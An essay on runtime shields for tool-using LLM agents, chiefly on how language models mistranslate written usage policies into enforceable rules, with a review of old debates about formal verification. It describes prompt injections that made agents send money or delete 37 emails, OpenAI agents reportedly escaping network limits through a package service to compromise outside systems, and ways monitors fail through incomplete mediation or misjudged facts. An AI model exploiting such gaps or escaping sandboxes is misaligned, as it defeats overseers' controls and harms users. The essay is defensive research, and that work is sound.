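# Safety assurance from a shield verified against a mistranslated usage policy

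## What a verified shield proves, and what it takes for granted

A tool-using agent is a large language model connected to software functions, called tools, that let it do things such as read a booking, issue a refund or send an email. A company that deploys one usually has a natural-language policy setting out what the agent may, must and must not do. The simplest approach is to paste the policy into the model's prompt and trust the model to comply. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tried this with a 26-billion-parameter open model working as an airline's customer-service agent. Of the tool calls that changed a record, 66.3% broke at least one of the policy clauses they checked, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation.

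A shield is a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action against a set of formal rules, called the specification, before the action runs, and blocks or replaces any action that breaks them. Because the rules have an exact meaning and the shield can be ordinary deterministic software, its builders can prove that it never lets through an action that breaks the rules. But the proof does not cover the earlier step, in which a person or, increasingly, a language model translated the written policy into those rules.

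### From a sentence to a blocked call

The airline agent comes from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which simulated customers ask to book, change and cancel flights. The agent's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The section on changing a booking, which *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces, also states that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It adds that the booking software does not check the rules on flight changes, so the agent has to apply them before calling the software.

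Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a compiler that turns a policy document into enforceable rules. A language model reads a policy sentence and proposes a rule, which the compiler stores with an identifier, a type, the tools the rule guards, a predicate, and the original sentence, kept for auditors. The predicate is a basic condition that the system must judge true or false at run time. A "forbidden" rule blocks calls to the guarded tools while its predicate is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks them until its predicate becomes true. The sentence about basic-economy tickets became a forbidden rule with the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy`, guarding `update_reservation_flights`, the tool that rewrites a booking. The rule therefore blocks that call when a customer with a basic-economy ticket wants a later flight. The compiler then confirmed, without going back to the policy text, that the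 predicate and the tool both exist, that the tool accepts the reservation number the predicate needs, and that no other rule for the same tool contradicts this one.

When the agent looks up the customer's booking, the shield stores the basic-economy cabin shown in the result as a fact. It takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, never from the agent's claims. If the agent has been persuaded that the customer is in business class, saying so doesn't change the stored facts. The agent then calls `update_reservation_flights`. The predicate is true, so the shield blocks the call, and the agent receives an error that names the rule and its clause so that it can try something else. The decision takes microseconds and doesn't involve a language model.

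The rule is nevertheless wrong. The tool that changes flights also changes cabins, so the rule stops a basic-economy customer from paying for a better seat on the same flights, which the policy allows. Yu and colleagues report this themselves. They replayed their rules over recorded conversations in which the unshielded agent had completed its task, and all 15 calls that this rule refused were attempts to change only the cabin. The policy plainly permitted at least four of them. The hand-written reference rules they used as a check contained the same misreading, so the check counted the refusals as correct.

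Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, formalised the same clause for their own shield, FORGE, with one more condition. Put in plain notation, their rule is:

Deny(*a*) ← *a* calls `update_reservation_flights` ∧ the reservation is in basic economy ∧ *a* changes the flights

The last condition permits a pure cabin change. A shield could enforce either version flawlessly. The versions differ because of mistranslation, which is any difference between what the specification permits and what the written policy permits. A mistranslation can be over-restrictive, like the NOMOS rule, which forbids something the policy allows, or under-restrictive, permitting something the policy forbids. There are several kinds of each error.

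### The chain from intention to effect

Between what an airline wants and what happens to a booking there are several steps, and each rests on something different.

| Stage | In the airline example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator intends | Presumably, that the cheapest fares carry no right to switch flights | The operator's own judgement |
| Written policy | The basic-economy sentence and the clauses around it | Good drafting |
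| Specification | The rule guarding `update_reservation_flights` | Correct translation |
| Run-time facts | This booking is in basic economy; this call changes its flights | Accurate records and correctly judged predicates |
| Shield's decision | Block | **The proof** |
| Effect in the world | The booking stays as it was | Every relevant call passing through the shield |

Of the items in the table, the proof covers only the decision. It establishes that, given this specification and these facts, the shield returns the verdict that the rules entail.

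### The guarantee and its conditions

FORGE shows how such a guarantee works, because Palumbo and colleagues state what it depends on. They treat the agent as a black box that may attempt anything. They insert code where the agent's framework dispatches tool calls and where it sends web requests. This code records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an edge from each event to any later event it may have influenced. It also suspends each security-relevant action until a component called the reference monitor returns a verdict.

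To judge an action *a*, the monitor assembles a finite set of facts *D*ₐ: the call and its arguments, the authenticated identity of whoever the agent is acting for, and the part of the graph that leads up to *a*. It then derives everything that follows from them under the specification *P*. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases, and evaluating them over a finite set of facts always terminates with a single result, written Eval(*P*, *D*ₐ). If the result contains Deny(*a*), the monitor blocks the action, even if another rule allows it. If it contains Allow(*a*) and no denial, the action runs. If it contains neither, the operator's chosen default applies.

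Two conditions have to hold. *Complete mediation* means that the monitor intercepts every policy-relevant action before it has any external effect. *Faithful observation* means that the facts supplied to the rules truly describe the relevant events, dependencies, actions and identities. The guarantee is then:

If mediation is complete and observation is faithful, then Deny(*a*) ∉ Eval(*P*, *D*ₐ) for every policy-relevant action *a* that executes.

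The shield guarantees that no executed action breaks the specification. Palumbo and colleagues describe this guarantee as holding by construction, because an action can execute only if the monitor releases it, and the monitor never releases an action for which the rules derive a denial. The argument does not depend on the model's reasoning, so the guarantee holds whether the model attempts a forbidden action because of a misunderstanding, instructions that an attacker planted in a document, or an aim of its own.

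The theorem does not depend on the content of *P* either. It holds equally for a specification that denies nothing, under which every call runs, and for one that denies every call, so its guarantee is relative to the specification. Palumbo and colleagues call their Datalog rules the "policy" and assume that it "faithfully represents the user's intended behavior"; if the rules permit an unsafe action, that action lies outside the guarantee. FORGE can use an off-the-shelf language model to translate natural language into these rules, but they acknowledge that this step has no formal guarantee. The model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text does not support, or misrepresent a condition. They treat ensuring that the rules are correct as a separate responsibility of whoever writes them, and offer some checks to help.

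The guarantee also depends on the interception code, the component that builds the graph, and the monitor itself. These form the trusted computing base, the parts of a system whose failure would void its guarantees. The graph records what *may* have influenced an action, so it can contain superfluous edges. The paper describes these as conservative because they can only lead to more blocking. That seems too broad, since the effect of an extra edge depends on the rule that uses it. The claim holds for a rule that denies an email tainted by an untrusted document. But if a rule requires a prior approval somewhere in the action's history, a superfluous edge could link the action to an approval that was never meant for it, and the shield would then permit too much.

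Some systems prove more than this about the agent's conduct, though still relative to a specification. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a plan, and an automated verifier checks every path through the plan against the specification before any tool runs. One airline rule, for example, allows a call to cancel a reservation only after an earlier call has confirmed that none of that reservation's flights has been flown. A plan that skips the check fails verification and goes back for repair. A monitor still examines each call at run time, because the agent may stray from its plan. *SOTERIA* reports 100% conformance to the specifications across 207 tasks and four models. A language model had drafted those specifications, and the researchers had then compared them with the policy by hand, clause by clause. Any error they missed in that comparison would not lower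 the conformance figure.

### Where shields come from

The technique grew up in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and may do damage while it learns. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to synthesise a shield, that is, compute one automatically. The user supplies a mathematical model of the environment, listing its states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every possible next state. The user also supplies a safety property in formal logic and a risk threshold δ. Software then computes the risk of taking action *a* in state *s*:

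risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ₛ′* P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *v*(*s′*)

Here *v*(*s′*) is the lowest probability, over all strategies, of violating the property from the next state *s′* within the remaining time horizon. An action counts as safe if its risk is at most δ. In the sample code, the property concerns reaching a state labelled "unsafe" within 15 steps, and δ is 5%. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe action.

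In this setting the safety property is formal from the start. An engineer can still label the wrong states "unsafe", but the label doesn't have to match a prose document, and most of the labour goes into modelling the environment. With shields for language-model agents, most of the labour tends to go into specifying the rules instead. FORGE and NOMOS need no predictive model of the airline, because they check each call based on what has already happened, but they do need a long list of rules, which are first written in prose.

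*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, explains why an agent's usage policy is hard to translate into a formal language. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent takes on whatever task the user types. The constraints on the agent come from prompts and regulations, which use words such as "sensitive" or "harmful" that depend on context and have no ready formal counterpart. The paper still argues for enforcement outside the model, but it treats verifying that a formal policy captures the intended constraints as an open research problem.

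An earlier design, *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), uses a language model to extract logical rules from regulations and company handbooks and refine them repeatedly, with optional review by human experts. Since some of the extracted rules might still be inaccurate, it gives each rule a learned weight instead of treating it as absolute. The shield allows an action if the weighted rules make taking it sufficiently probable compared with not taking it. This limits the damage from a bad rule, but it also gives up the guarantee described above, because other considerations can outweigh a correct rule.

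### Mistranslation and three other faults

Even if every rule in a shield matches the written policy, the agent can do something its operator never wanted, because the policy itself may be faulty. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the airline policy and found that its basic-economy clause does not settle whether a customer may upgrade out of basic economy and then change the flight as the holder of a better ticket. Each step is permitted on its own. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found this route in a task where the benchmark expected a refusal, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*. The benchmark's maintainers have not settled the question either, since Cao reports that a later version allows the workaround in one task and refuses it in another under the same clause. A faithful specification would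 contain the same gap. The faulty NOMOS rule closes it only by accident, because it blocks the upgrade too.

A predicate can also get the wrong value at run time even when the policy and the rule are both sound. Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to a personal assistant that tells its owner's manager when the owner is free. Their rule forbids replies that include reasons, and a language model judges whether each reply does. If that model misses a cleverly worded mention of a doctor's appointment, the assistant reveals a private fact even though the rule is correct. This is a failure of faithful observation, and they note that nobody has yet measured how often it happens under attack.

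A misjudgement is sometimes hard to tell from a mistranslation. For a banking agent, Yu and colleagues compiled a rule that no change goes through unless the user requested it. The predicate behind the rule counts any payment to someone in the account's transaction history as requested. In 8 of 288 attack tests, the agent followed an attacker's text and sent money to such a payee, and the shield allowed the payment. The predicate gave the answer its definition prescribes, and anyone comparing that definition with the clause could have found the discrepancy before any call ran. The discrepancy is therefore better classed as an under-restrictive error in the specification.

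Lastly, an action may never reach the shield. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal training and evaluation behind network restrictions, got out through a shared service for downloading software packages. The restrictions covered the agents' direct connections, but the package service could make outside requests on their behalf, and the agents used it to compromise systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Mediation was incomplete, so better rules for the direct connections would not have helped. Customer-service shields have a less serious version of the problem. The NOMOS shield governs an agent's tool calls but not what it says, so an airline agent could still promise a customer a free flight change in the chat.

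FORGE's two conditions explicitly cover the misread predicate and the unguarded channel. Its assumption about the policy is that the Datalog rules match the user's intention. This leaves out the written policy, so it doesn't separate drafting errors from translation errors. A reviewer can find a mistranslation by comparing the rules with the written policy, but to find a flaw in the policy itself, somebody has to ask the operator what it was for. Errors that make the rules too permissive are also hard to notice, because Palumbo and colleagues, like most builders of shields, count as a violation an executed action that breaches the *specified* policy. When the specification permits what the written policy forbids, the shield derives no denial, both conditions remain satisfied, and the violation count stays at zero.

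## How formal rules misstate written policies

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for correctly translating a written policy into a specification, called mutual entailment. In every state that the deployed agent can reach, the specification must permit exactly the actions that the policy permits. Differences that matter only in unreachable states are harmless and do not count as errors. For example, the airline policy allows at most five passengers per booking. If the booking software could not accept a sixth passenger anyway, a specification without this limit would still be correct.

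### Two directions of error

Let *h* be everything that has happened in a session so far and *a* the action that the agent now proposes. Of all the pairs (*h*, *a*) that can arise in the deployment, let *W* contain those in which the written policy permits the action, and *S* those in which the specification permits it. The translation is correct if *S* = *W*. Otherwise at least one of these sets has something in it:

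- *S* \ *W* contains what the specification permits and the written policy forbids. Its members are the under-restrictive errors, and together they form the gap.
- *W* \ *S* contains what the written policy permits and the specification forbids. Its members are the over-restrictive errors.

A single rule can both block actions the policy allows and allow actions it forbids. The policy for the telecom agent in τ²-bench includes the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". When Yu and colleagues compiled this policy while developing NOMOS, they got a rule that forbids payment requests while an overdue bill is outstanding. The rule therefore blocks legitimate requests for overdue bills and allows requests when nothing is overdue. Blocking every payment request would stop the forbidden requests but still block the legitimate ones, while deleting the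 rule would allow both. Only reversing the condition corrects both errors.

### Why nobody can check the criterion directly

The definition treats *W* as a fixed set, but a prose policy rarely specifies one. The airline and retail policies both require the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. If the agent announces two changes and the customer says yes once, it is unclear whether the agent may make both. Yu and colleagues read the clause as requiring a separate yes for each change. On that reading, 30.8% of the unshielded retail agent's record-changing calls broke at least one checked clause. If one yes covers everything the agent has announced, the figure is 13.6%.

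The word "if" causes a similar problem. Under the airline policy, a flight "can be cancelled if any of the following is true". The conditions listed include the customer having booked within the last 24 hours and the airline having cancelled the flight. The compiled rule forbids a cancellation when none of the conditions applies. Yu and colleagues call this the contrapositive of the clause, but strictly it is the inverse, which follows only if the list is complete. The drafter almost certainly meant the list to be complete but didn't write that, so the translator has to add the assumption.

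It can be unclear which sentences in a policy set rules. The retail policy includes a reminder to collect all the items a customer wants to change into one list before calling the tool. This looks like advice on how to work, but NOMOS compiled it into a prohibition on item changes and exchanges in which the number of items doesn't match.

Using another model to judge compliance does not remove the ambiguity. Yu and colleagues showed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversations leading up to 160 tool calls, together with the relevant clauses, and asked whether each call complied. Its verdicts matched those of a hand-written checker 51.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 were about how to interpret the confirmation clause. In 30, the model got a fact wrong, such as whether a flight had already departed. The checker was wrong in three, and one remained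 unresolved.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that any automated procedure for judging whether a policy and its specification entail each other is probabilistic, because natural language is ambiguous at every level. The paper suggests three weaker goals, all open research problems. The first is to settle what words such as "sensitive" or "trusted" refer to before comparing the two texts, since agreement between them has no definite meaning until then. The second is to restrict the form of both texts enough to make automated comparison reliable. The third is to develop translators that come with a bound on how far their output can diverge from the source.

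NOMOS moves towards the first two goals by making the model choose from a fixed vocabulary of predicates (34 for the airline, retail and telecom agents). But someone has to write those predicates, and the compiler doesn't check that a predicate means what the clause means. For now, a cautious reviewer can reserve the word "error" for specifications that are wrong on every reasonable reading of the policy. Blocking a basic-economy customer's cabin upgrade meets that standard because the policy explicitly permits the upgrade, but demanding a second "yes" does not.

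### Defects visible in the rule itself

Some mistranslations are detectable without the policy text because the resulting rule could not work under any policy. NOMOS checks for these automatically. Its compiler splits the policy into clauses and has a language model extract rules from them five times, since the output varies between runs. It then checks every candidate rule and keeps those that most runs produced.

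The checks need only the rule, the list of tools with their arguments, and two tables that a person prepares in advance. One table, Enable(*p*), lists the tools that can change the predicate *p* so that the rule stops blocking. The other, Reads(*p*), lists the arguments that *p* inspects. For a rule with predicate *p* that guards a set of tools *T*, the main steps are:

1. If Enable(*p*) lists tools but the agent has none of them, reject the rule, because nothing could ever lift the block.
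2. If the rule demands the customer's confirmation, remove from *T* every tool that only looks up information.
3. If *p* reads any arguments, remove from *T* every tool that accepts none of them.
4. Remove from *T* every tool in Enable(*p*).
5. If *T* is now empty, reject the rule.

A clause in the retail policy shows why step 4 is needed. It requires the agent to begin each conversation by authenticating the customer, which means finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. In four of the 53 retail candidates, the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating. No retail conversation could have got past this deadlock. The compiler kept the rule but removed the two lookup tools from its guarded set. But the check examines only one rule at a time, so two rules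 can still deadlock if each guards the tool needed to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues found that such a pair loads without being flagged.

The mismatch that step 3 checks for can produce an inert rule, which is in the specification but can never block anything. Yu and colleagues found this fault when using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote and compiled a one-page policy for each of its four settings. One of their predicates, `recipient_unknown`, inspects a call's `recipient` argument to check whether the agent is writing to somebody the user never mentioned. The compiler attached it to the email tool, whose argument is called `recipients`. With nothing to inspect, the predicate came out false and the rule never blocked an email, although anyone skimming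 the specification would have seen a rule against emailing unknown recipients. In the office-assistant setting, five of the six predicate-tool pairings had this fault, and attacks succeeded in 7.7% of tests, against 7.3% with no shield. A further check now catches the mismatch and substitutes a broader predicate, which errs towards refusal.

In the airline specification, the same kind of mismatch would have blocked the tool permanently. Whether such an error blocks permitted calls or allows forbidden ones depends on what the shield does when it lacks the information a condition needs. NOMOS's precondition rules block the call when a supporting fact is missing, whereas its forbidden rules let the call through. FORGE has a similar weakness. Palumbo and colleagues follow the Datalog convention that anything not derivable from the recorded facts counts as false, so a prohibition that depends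 on a misnamed fact would never fire.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe another way a rule can end up having no effect. They had a language model translate sentences about who may use which records into Rego, the rule language of a widely used authorisation engine. When a sentence forbade something, the model often set the default answer to "not allowed" instead of writing an active prohibition. The file compiled and passed an automatic style check even though the intended prohibition was missing.

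In the two compilations that Yu and colleagues used for their main results, the checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline candidates (36.7%) and 7 of 53 retail candidates (13.2%).

| Defect | Effect if enforced | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule guards all tools, and the compiler cannot narrow it to particular ones | Blocks unrelated actions | 11 | 2 |
| Predicate reads an argument that the tool lacks | Blocks the tool permanently | 8 | 1 |
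| No tool available to the agent can satisfy the condition | Blocks the tool permanently | 5 | 0 |
| Rule demands confirmation for look-ups | Customer has to approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
| Rule guards the tools that would satisfy it | Deadlock | 0 | 4 |

These percentages count candidates rather than clauses, and the model read each policy five times, so a single misreading could count five times. For instance, five airline candidates attach the clause about travel insurance to the tool for changing flights. The percentages also leave out clauses for which the model proposed no rule, and rules that function but mean the wrong thing. After the compiler repaired or rejected the defective candidates, merged duplicates and dropped candidates without majority support, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

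To find out what a company would have deployed without the checks, Yu and colleagues ran a separate extraction and compiled the same 69 airline and 46 retail candidates repeatedly with different checks switched off. With every check on, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function. With every check off, it produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not function. Here, a rule "cannot function" if it deadlocks, can never be satisfied, or reads an argument that its tool lacks.

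Switching off one check at a time let through at most three such rules for the airline and one for retail, so several of the faulty rules would probably have failed more than one check. The measure also misses some defects. With only the check on overly broad rules switched off, every rule could function, but one about compensation eligibility also guarded the tool that books flights. The experiment used one frozen sample per policy, from the same 26-billion-parameter model, so the exact proportions may not hold for other policies or models.

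The checks were still needed with a stronger model. Yu and colleagues also compiled the airline policy with a frontier model, and six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the guarded tool does not have. One rule in the output required authentication, although the airline agent has no tool to authenticate anyone. That rule guarded all 14 of the agent's tools and would have blocked every call. NOMOS repeats most of its checks when it loads the rule file, and it removed the rule at that point.

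### Defects visible only against the policy or in use

A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy, as the basic-economy rule does by covering more than its clause. A reviewer could find this error from the text alone, but only by reading that clause together with the one that permits cabin changes. The hand-written checker has the same error, and it counted ten cabin changes as violations although they broke no other clause it covered.

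Other rules permit actions that their clause forbids. The policy that Yu and colleagues wrote for AgentDojo's travel assistant allows a new calendar event only if the user requested its title and participants. The compiled rule requires only that the user has requested some change. In one test, the user had asked the assistant to send an email, and the assistant encountered a planted instruction to create an event for booking a hotel room. The email request satisfied the rule, so the shield allowed the event. The same rule can also be too strict. It detects requests by looking for certain verbs, which do not include "add", so the shield blocked an event that a user had asked the assistant to add.

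In another extraction from the same policy, the same model produced a rule that compares the event's title with the user's request. That rule would have blocked the planted event, so whether the specification had this gap depended on chance variation in the model's output.

A similar rule for the office assistant did more damage. The clause about deleting emails depends on whether the assistant itself sent them, but the compiled rule, though well formed, again checks only that the user has asked for some change. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the agent followed planted instructions and deleted 37 of the user's existing emails across eight tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found the same kind of weakening in well-formed access rules. Their model turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse and dropped qualifiers such as "when assigned".

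The reversed telecom rule also passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which the unshielded agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. The same predicate guarded the tool for resuming a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The fault therefore lay in applying the predicate to the payment request tool, and discarding the whole rule would also have removed a sound restriction on resuming lines.

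People also reverse conditionals (writing *Q* → *P* for *P* → *Q*) and misplace negations. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists both among the error types that Barker-Plummer and colleagues identified in 2008, in a study of 604,000 faulty translations into logic by students. To reduce reversals, NOMOS lets the model state only a condition for blocking a call, and the compiler uses that condition to determine whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. Yu and colleagues report that this eliminated the inverted rules that free-form extraction had produced for one of their policies. Inverted rules are still possible, because the model can choose the wrong condition from the vocabulary.

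Replay exposed the telecom error because the rule refused legitimate calls, but an omitted clause produces no refusals and leaves no rule to inspect. The retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, and it doesn't let a customer exchange an item for the same item. NOMOS compiled neither clause. It had proposed rules from only 8 of the retail policy's 12 sections and 6 of the airline policy's 8. The hand-written checker also covered both clauses incompletely, and Yu and colleagues discovered this only when they examined its disagreements with Claude. After they corrected the checker, the two clauses accounted for 21 of the 40 violations that the retail shield had let through.

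An omission can also affect a single tool. The retail confirmation rule is correct for the tools it covers, but it does not cover the tool that changes a customer's stored address, and nine more of the 40 violations were calls to that tool. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports a less obvious form of omission in 1,148 access rules that a model extracted from 714 sentences. The most common error was to record a permission or duty as a containment, which states only that one element of the system belongs to another. The output then had an entry for the sentence but no permission or duty to compare with the sentence's meaning.

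### Accuracy figures from other systems

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) evaluated generated rules by their effect on agents' behaviour. AgentSpec is a language for writing run-time constraints on agents. They had OpenAI's o1 use it to write rules for a coding agent, a household robot and a self-driving car. For the coding agent and the robot, they gave o1 a tenth of the hazardous scenarios as examples and tested the rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

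For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were risky, and recall the share of risky actions that were blocked. By those definitions, the rules missed about 29% of the risky actions, and about 4% of the actions they blocked were safe. But the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which would make it the recall. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether the rules more often missed risky actions or blocked safe ones.

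Some individual rules were clearly too broad and others too narrow. Given a guideline against pouring liquids where this could cause harm, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Its speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. A rule meant to protect critical configuration files covered those named in the examples but missed similar ones. Most of these tests compare the rules with a set of hazards instead of a policy document, so they measure the rules' usefulness more than their faithfulness to a policy. They are also weak evidence about current models, since o1 dates from 2024.

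Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy come closer to measuring translation itself. They counted a Rego rule as correct if it compiled, passed the style check, and correctly handled one test request it should allow and one it should refuse. With a single prompt, the model produced correct rules for 15.3% of 372 policy sentences. Breaking the task into steps, restricting the model to the organisation's own vocabulary and automatically repairing common faults raised this to 50.3%. The single prompt mistranslated 62.5% of the prohibitions, and the full system 12.5%. The overall scores are only a rough guide to whether rules preserve meaning, because a rule can fail on style alone or pass with an error that neither test covers. The researchers therefore describe their standard as operational validity, not full equivalence with the policy's intent.

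Language models produce valid syntax much more reliably than they preserve a rule's meaning. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. They found that leading models write syntactically valid formulas more than 90% of the time in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. The gap between syntax and meaning was widest in PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Translations counted as correct if an automatic check found them equivalent to reference translations.

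Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the figures on meaning "very low", their lowest grade, because the figures rest on a single benchmark, which the review cites through an earlier survey. One person did the review's original screening, and a later check by three of its authors found ten relevant studies that the first search had missed. Planning problems also differ from usage policies, and GPT-4o, like o1, is a model from 2024. The 24.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current model would translate an airline policy correctly. The contrast between valid form and correct meaning has broader support. More than a third of the airline candidates were structurally defective, although none of the NOMOS candidates was rejected for naming a nonexistent tool.

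## The case that verification only moves trust into the specification

Translators often produce well-formed rules with the wrong meaning, which invites an old objection to formal verification. Before adding a shield, the operator had to trust the agent to follow the written policy. Now the operator has to trust the specification to express that policy, so the proof seems only to have moved the trust. Applied to shields, the argument runs as follows:

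1. The proof is conditional. It establishes that no executed action breaks the specification.
2. No proof connects the specification to the written policy.
3. Errors in the specification are no easier to find than errors in the agent's behaviour.
4. Therefore the proof adds no assurance that the agent follows the written policy.

The first two premises are true of every shield described so far, but they support only a weak conclusion, namely that confidence in the shielded agent depends on confidence in the specification. Let *C* be the claim that the specification permits nothing that the written policy forbids. If the shield intercepts every relevant call and works from accurate facts, then whenever *C* is true, no tool call can break the policy. So:

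P(no violation) ≥ P(*C*)

This lower bound is useless without evidence for *C*, but strong evidence for *C* gives the operator equally strong assurance about the agent's tool calls, however unreliable the model is. The shield's value therefore depends on whether reviewers can establish *C* more easily than they can establish that the unshielded agent complies, and only the third premise rules that out. Even that premise doesn't strictly yield the conclusion, since a violation also requires the agent to attempt something in the gap. But if the premise were true, operators would have much less reason to use a shield.

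### Where the first two premises come from

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked the project of proving programs correct. Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after colleagues have read its proof, restated it and used it elsewhere, whereas nobody would ever read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also argued that because the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, the transition between them must be informal. As self-described antiformalists, they did not count this against verification themselves and only wondered how its supporters accounted for the informal step.

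They also argued that showing a program matches its specification is worth something only if people derived the two separately. In practice, when a program fails, developers change it in light of the specification, or change the specification in light of the failure, so neither is an independent check on the other. A shield's rules come from the policy rather than the agent, which helps. But if the same model translates the policy and acts as the agent, it can misread the same sentence in both roles. Yu and colleagues, for instance, used one model both to translate the airline policy and to serve the airline's customers.

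Other parts of the paper are now out of date. De Millo and colleagues thought that no system large enough for real work could be verified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, now has a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires for every input. The informal step remained, and the specification took experts years to write.

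Introducing his *Letter to the Editor* in reply to the 1979 paper, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credits the paper with excellent observations but objects that it compared a sensible engineering approach that ignores verification with an unrealistic view of verification held only by naive supporters, though he concedes that there were quite a few of them. The complaint has lasted, and Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when the computer scientist Harry Lewis chose the paper for a collection of classics, one of Lewis's colleagues accused it of polemical overreach.

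The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith came closer to the third premise in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. The paper begins with an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a specification written at the time would probably have left it out too, and a proof that the program met that specification would not have revealed the omission. Smith distinguishes a program's relation to the model of the world behind it, which proofs can address, from that model's relation to the world, for which there was no theory. He adds that specifications are very complex and "just as subject to bugs and design errors" as programs.

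His example is a program to factor numbers. The specification requires two numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*, where *C* is the number to be factored. The programmer proves that the program satisfies this, gives it 14, and gets back 1 and 14. Ruling out 1 as an answer does not fully repair the specification, because −1 and −14 would still satisfy it. The example shows that a program can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless. But it also counts against the third premise, because a single trial was enough to expose the mistake.

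Smith's other example, a contract for a refrigerator, is harder to answer. A buyer can specify the temperature, power consumption and price, and still forget to say that the refrigerator must not fling objects across the room when someone opens the door. Nobody could write down every such expectation. A shield's specification is easier to get right because it only has to match a written policy, not everything the operator would want.

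Ladkin, a critic of Smith's essay, calls its conclusion about verification drastic. Smith denies that proving launch systems correct would let people sleep more easily. But he also calls proofs very useful, because trying to construct one forces developers to state their assumptions and often uncovers bugs.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program, which he treated as a causal model of that structure. He concluded that verification could never guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory. For a shield, this means that a proof about how the monitor evaluates rules cannot guarantee that the server running the monitor will work. Fetzer's argument supports the first premise, but it makes the guarantee depend on the machine rather than the specification.

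In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues angrily called Fetzer's article a "straw man" for claiming that the field promised absolute guarantees. They wrote that the technical literature carefully described the limits of proofs, and that Fetzer's reasoning would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. In his printed response, Fetzer cited the computer scientists Hoare and Dijkstra as people who had made such promises. But he denied having concluded that verification was useless, and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. Neither side defended an unconditional guarantee for a running system or showed that a conditional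 one is worthless.

### The same dispute over AI

In AI safety, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes this argument against two proposals for mathematically guaranteed systems in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system safe relative to both. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that what they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that in the first scheme "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality well enough. Hatfield-Dodds recommends spending the effort directly on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and arguing why it would or would not happen.

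That recommendation compares the resources that different approaches need, so it is close to the third premise. It applies less strongly to shields such as FORGE and NOMOS, which need no predictive model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds also gives a reason for putting the rules outside the model: even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools to analyse usefully. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds favours verification as one part of a portfolio and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

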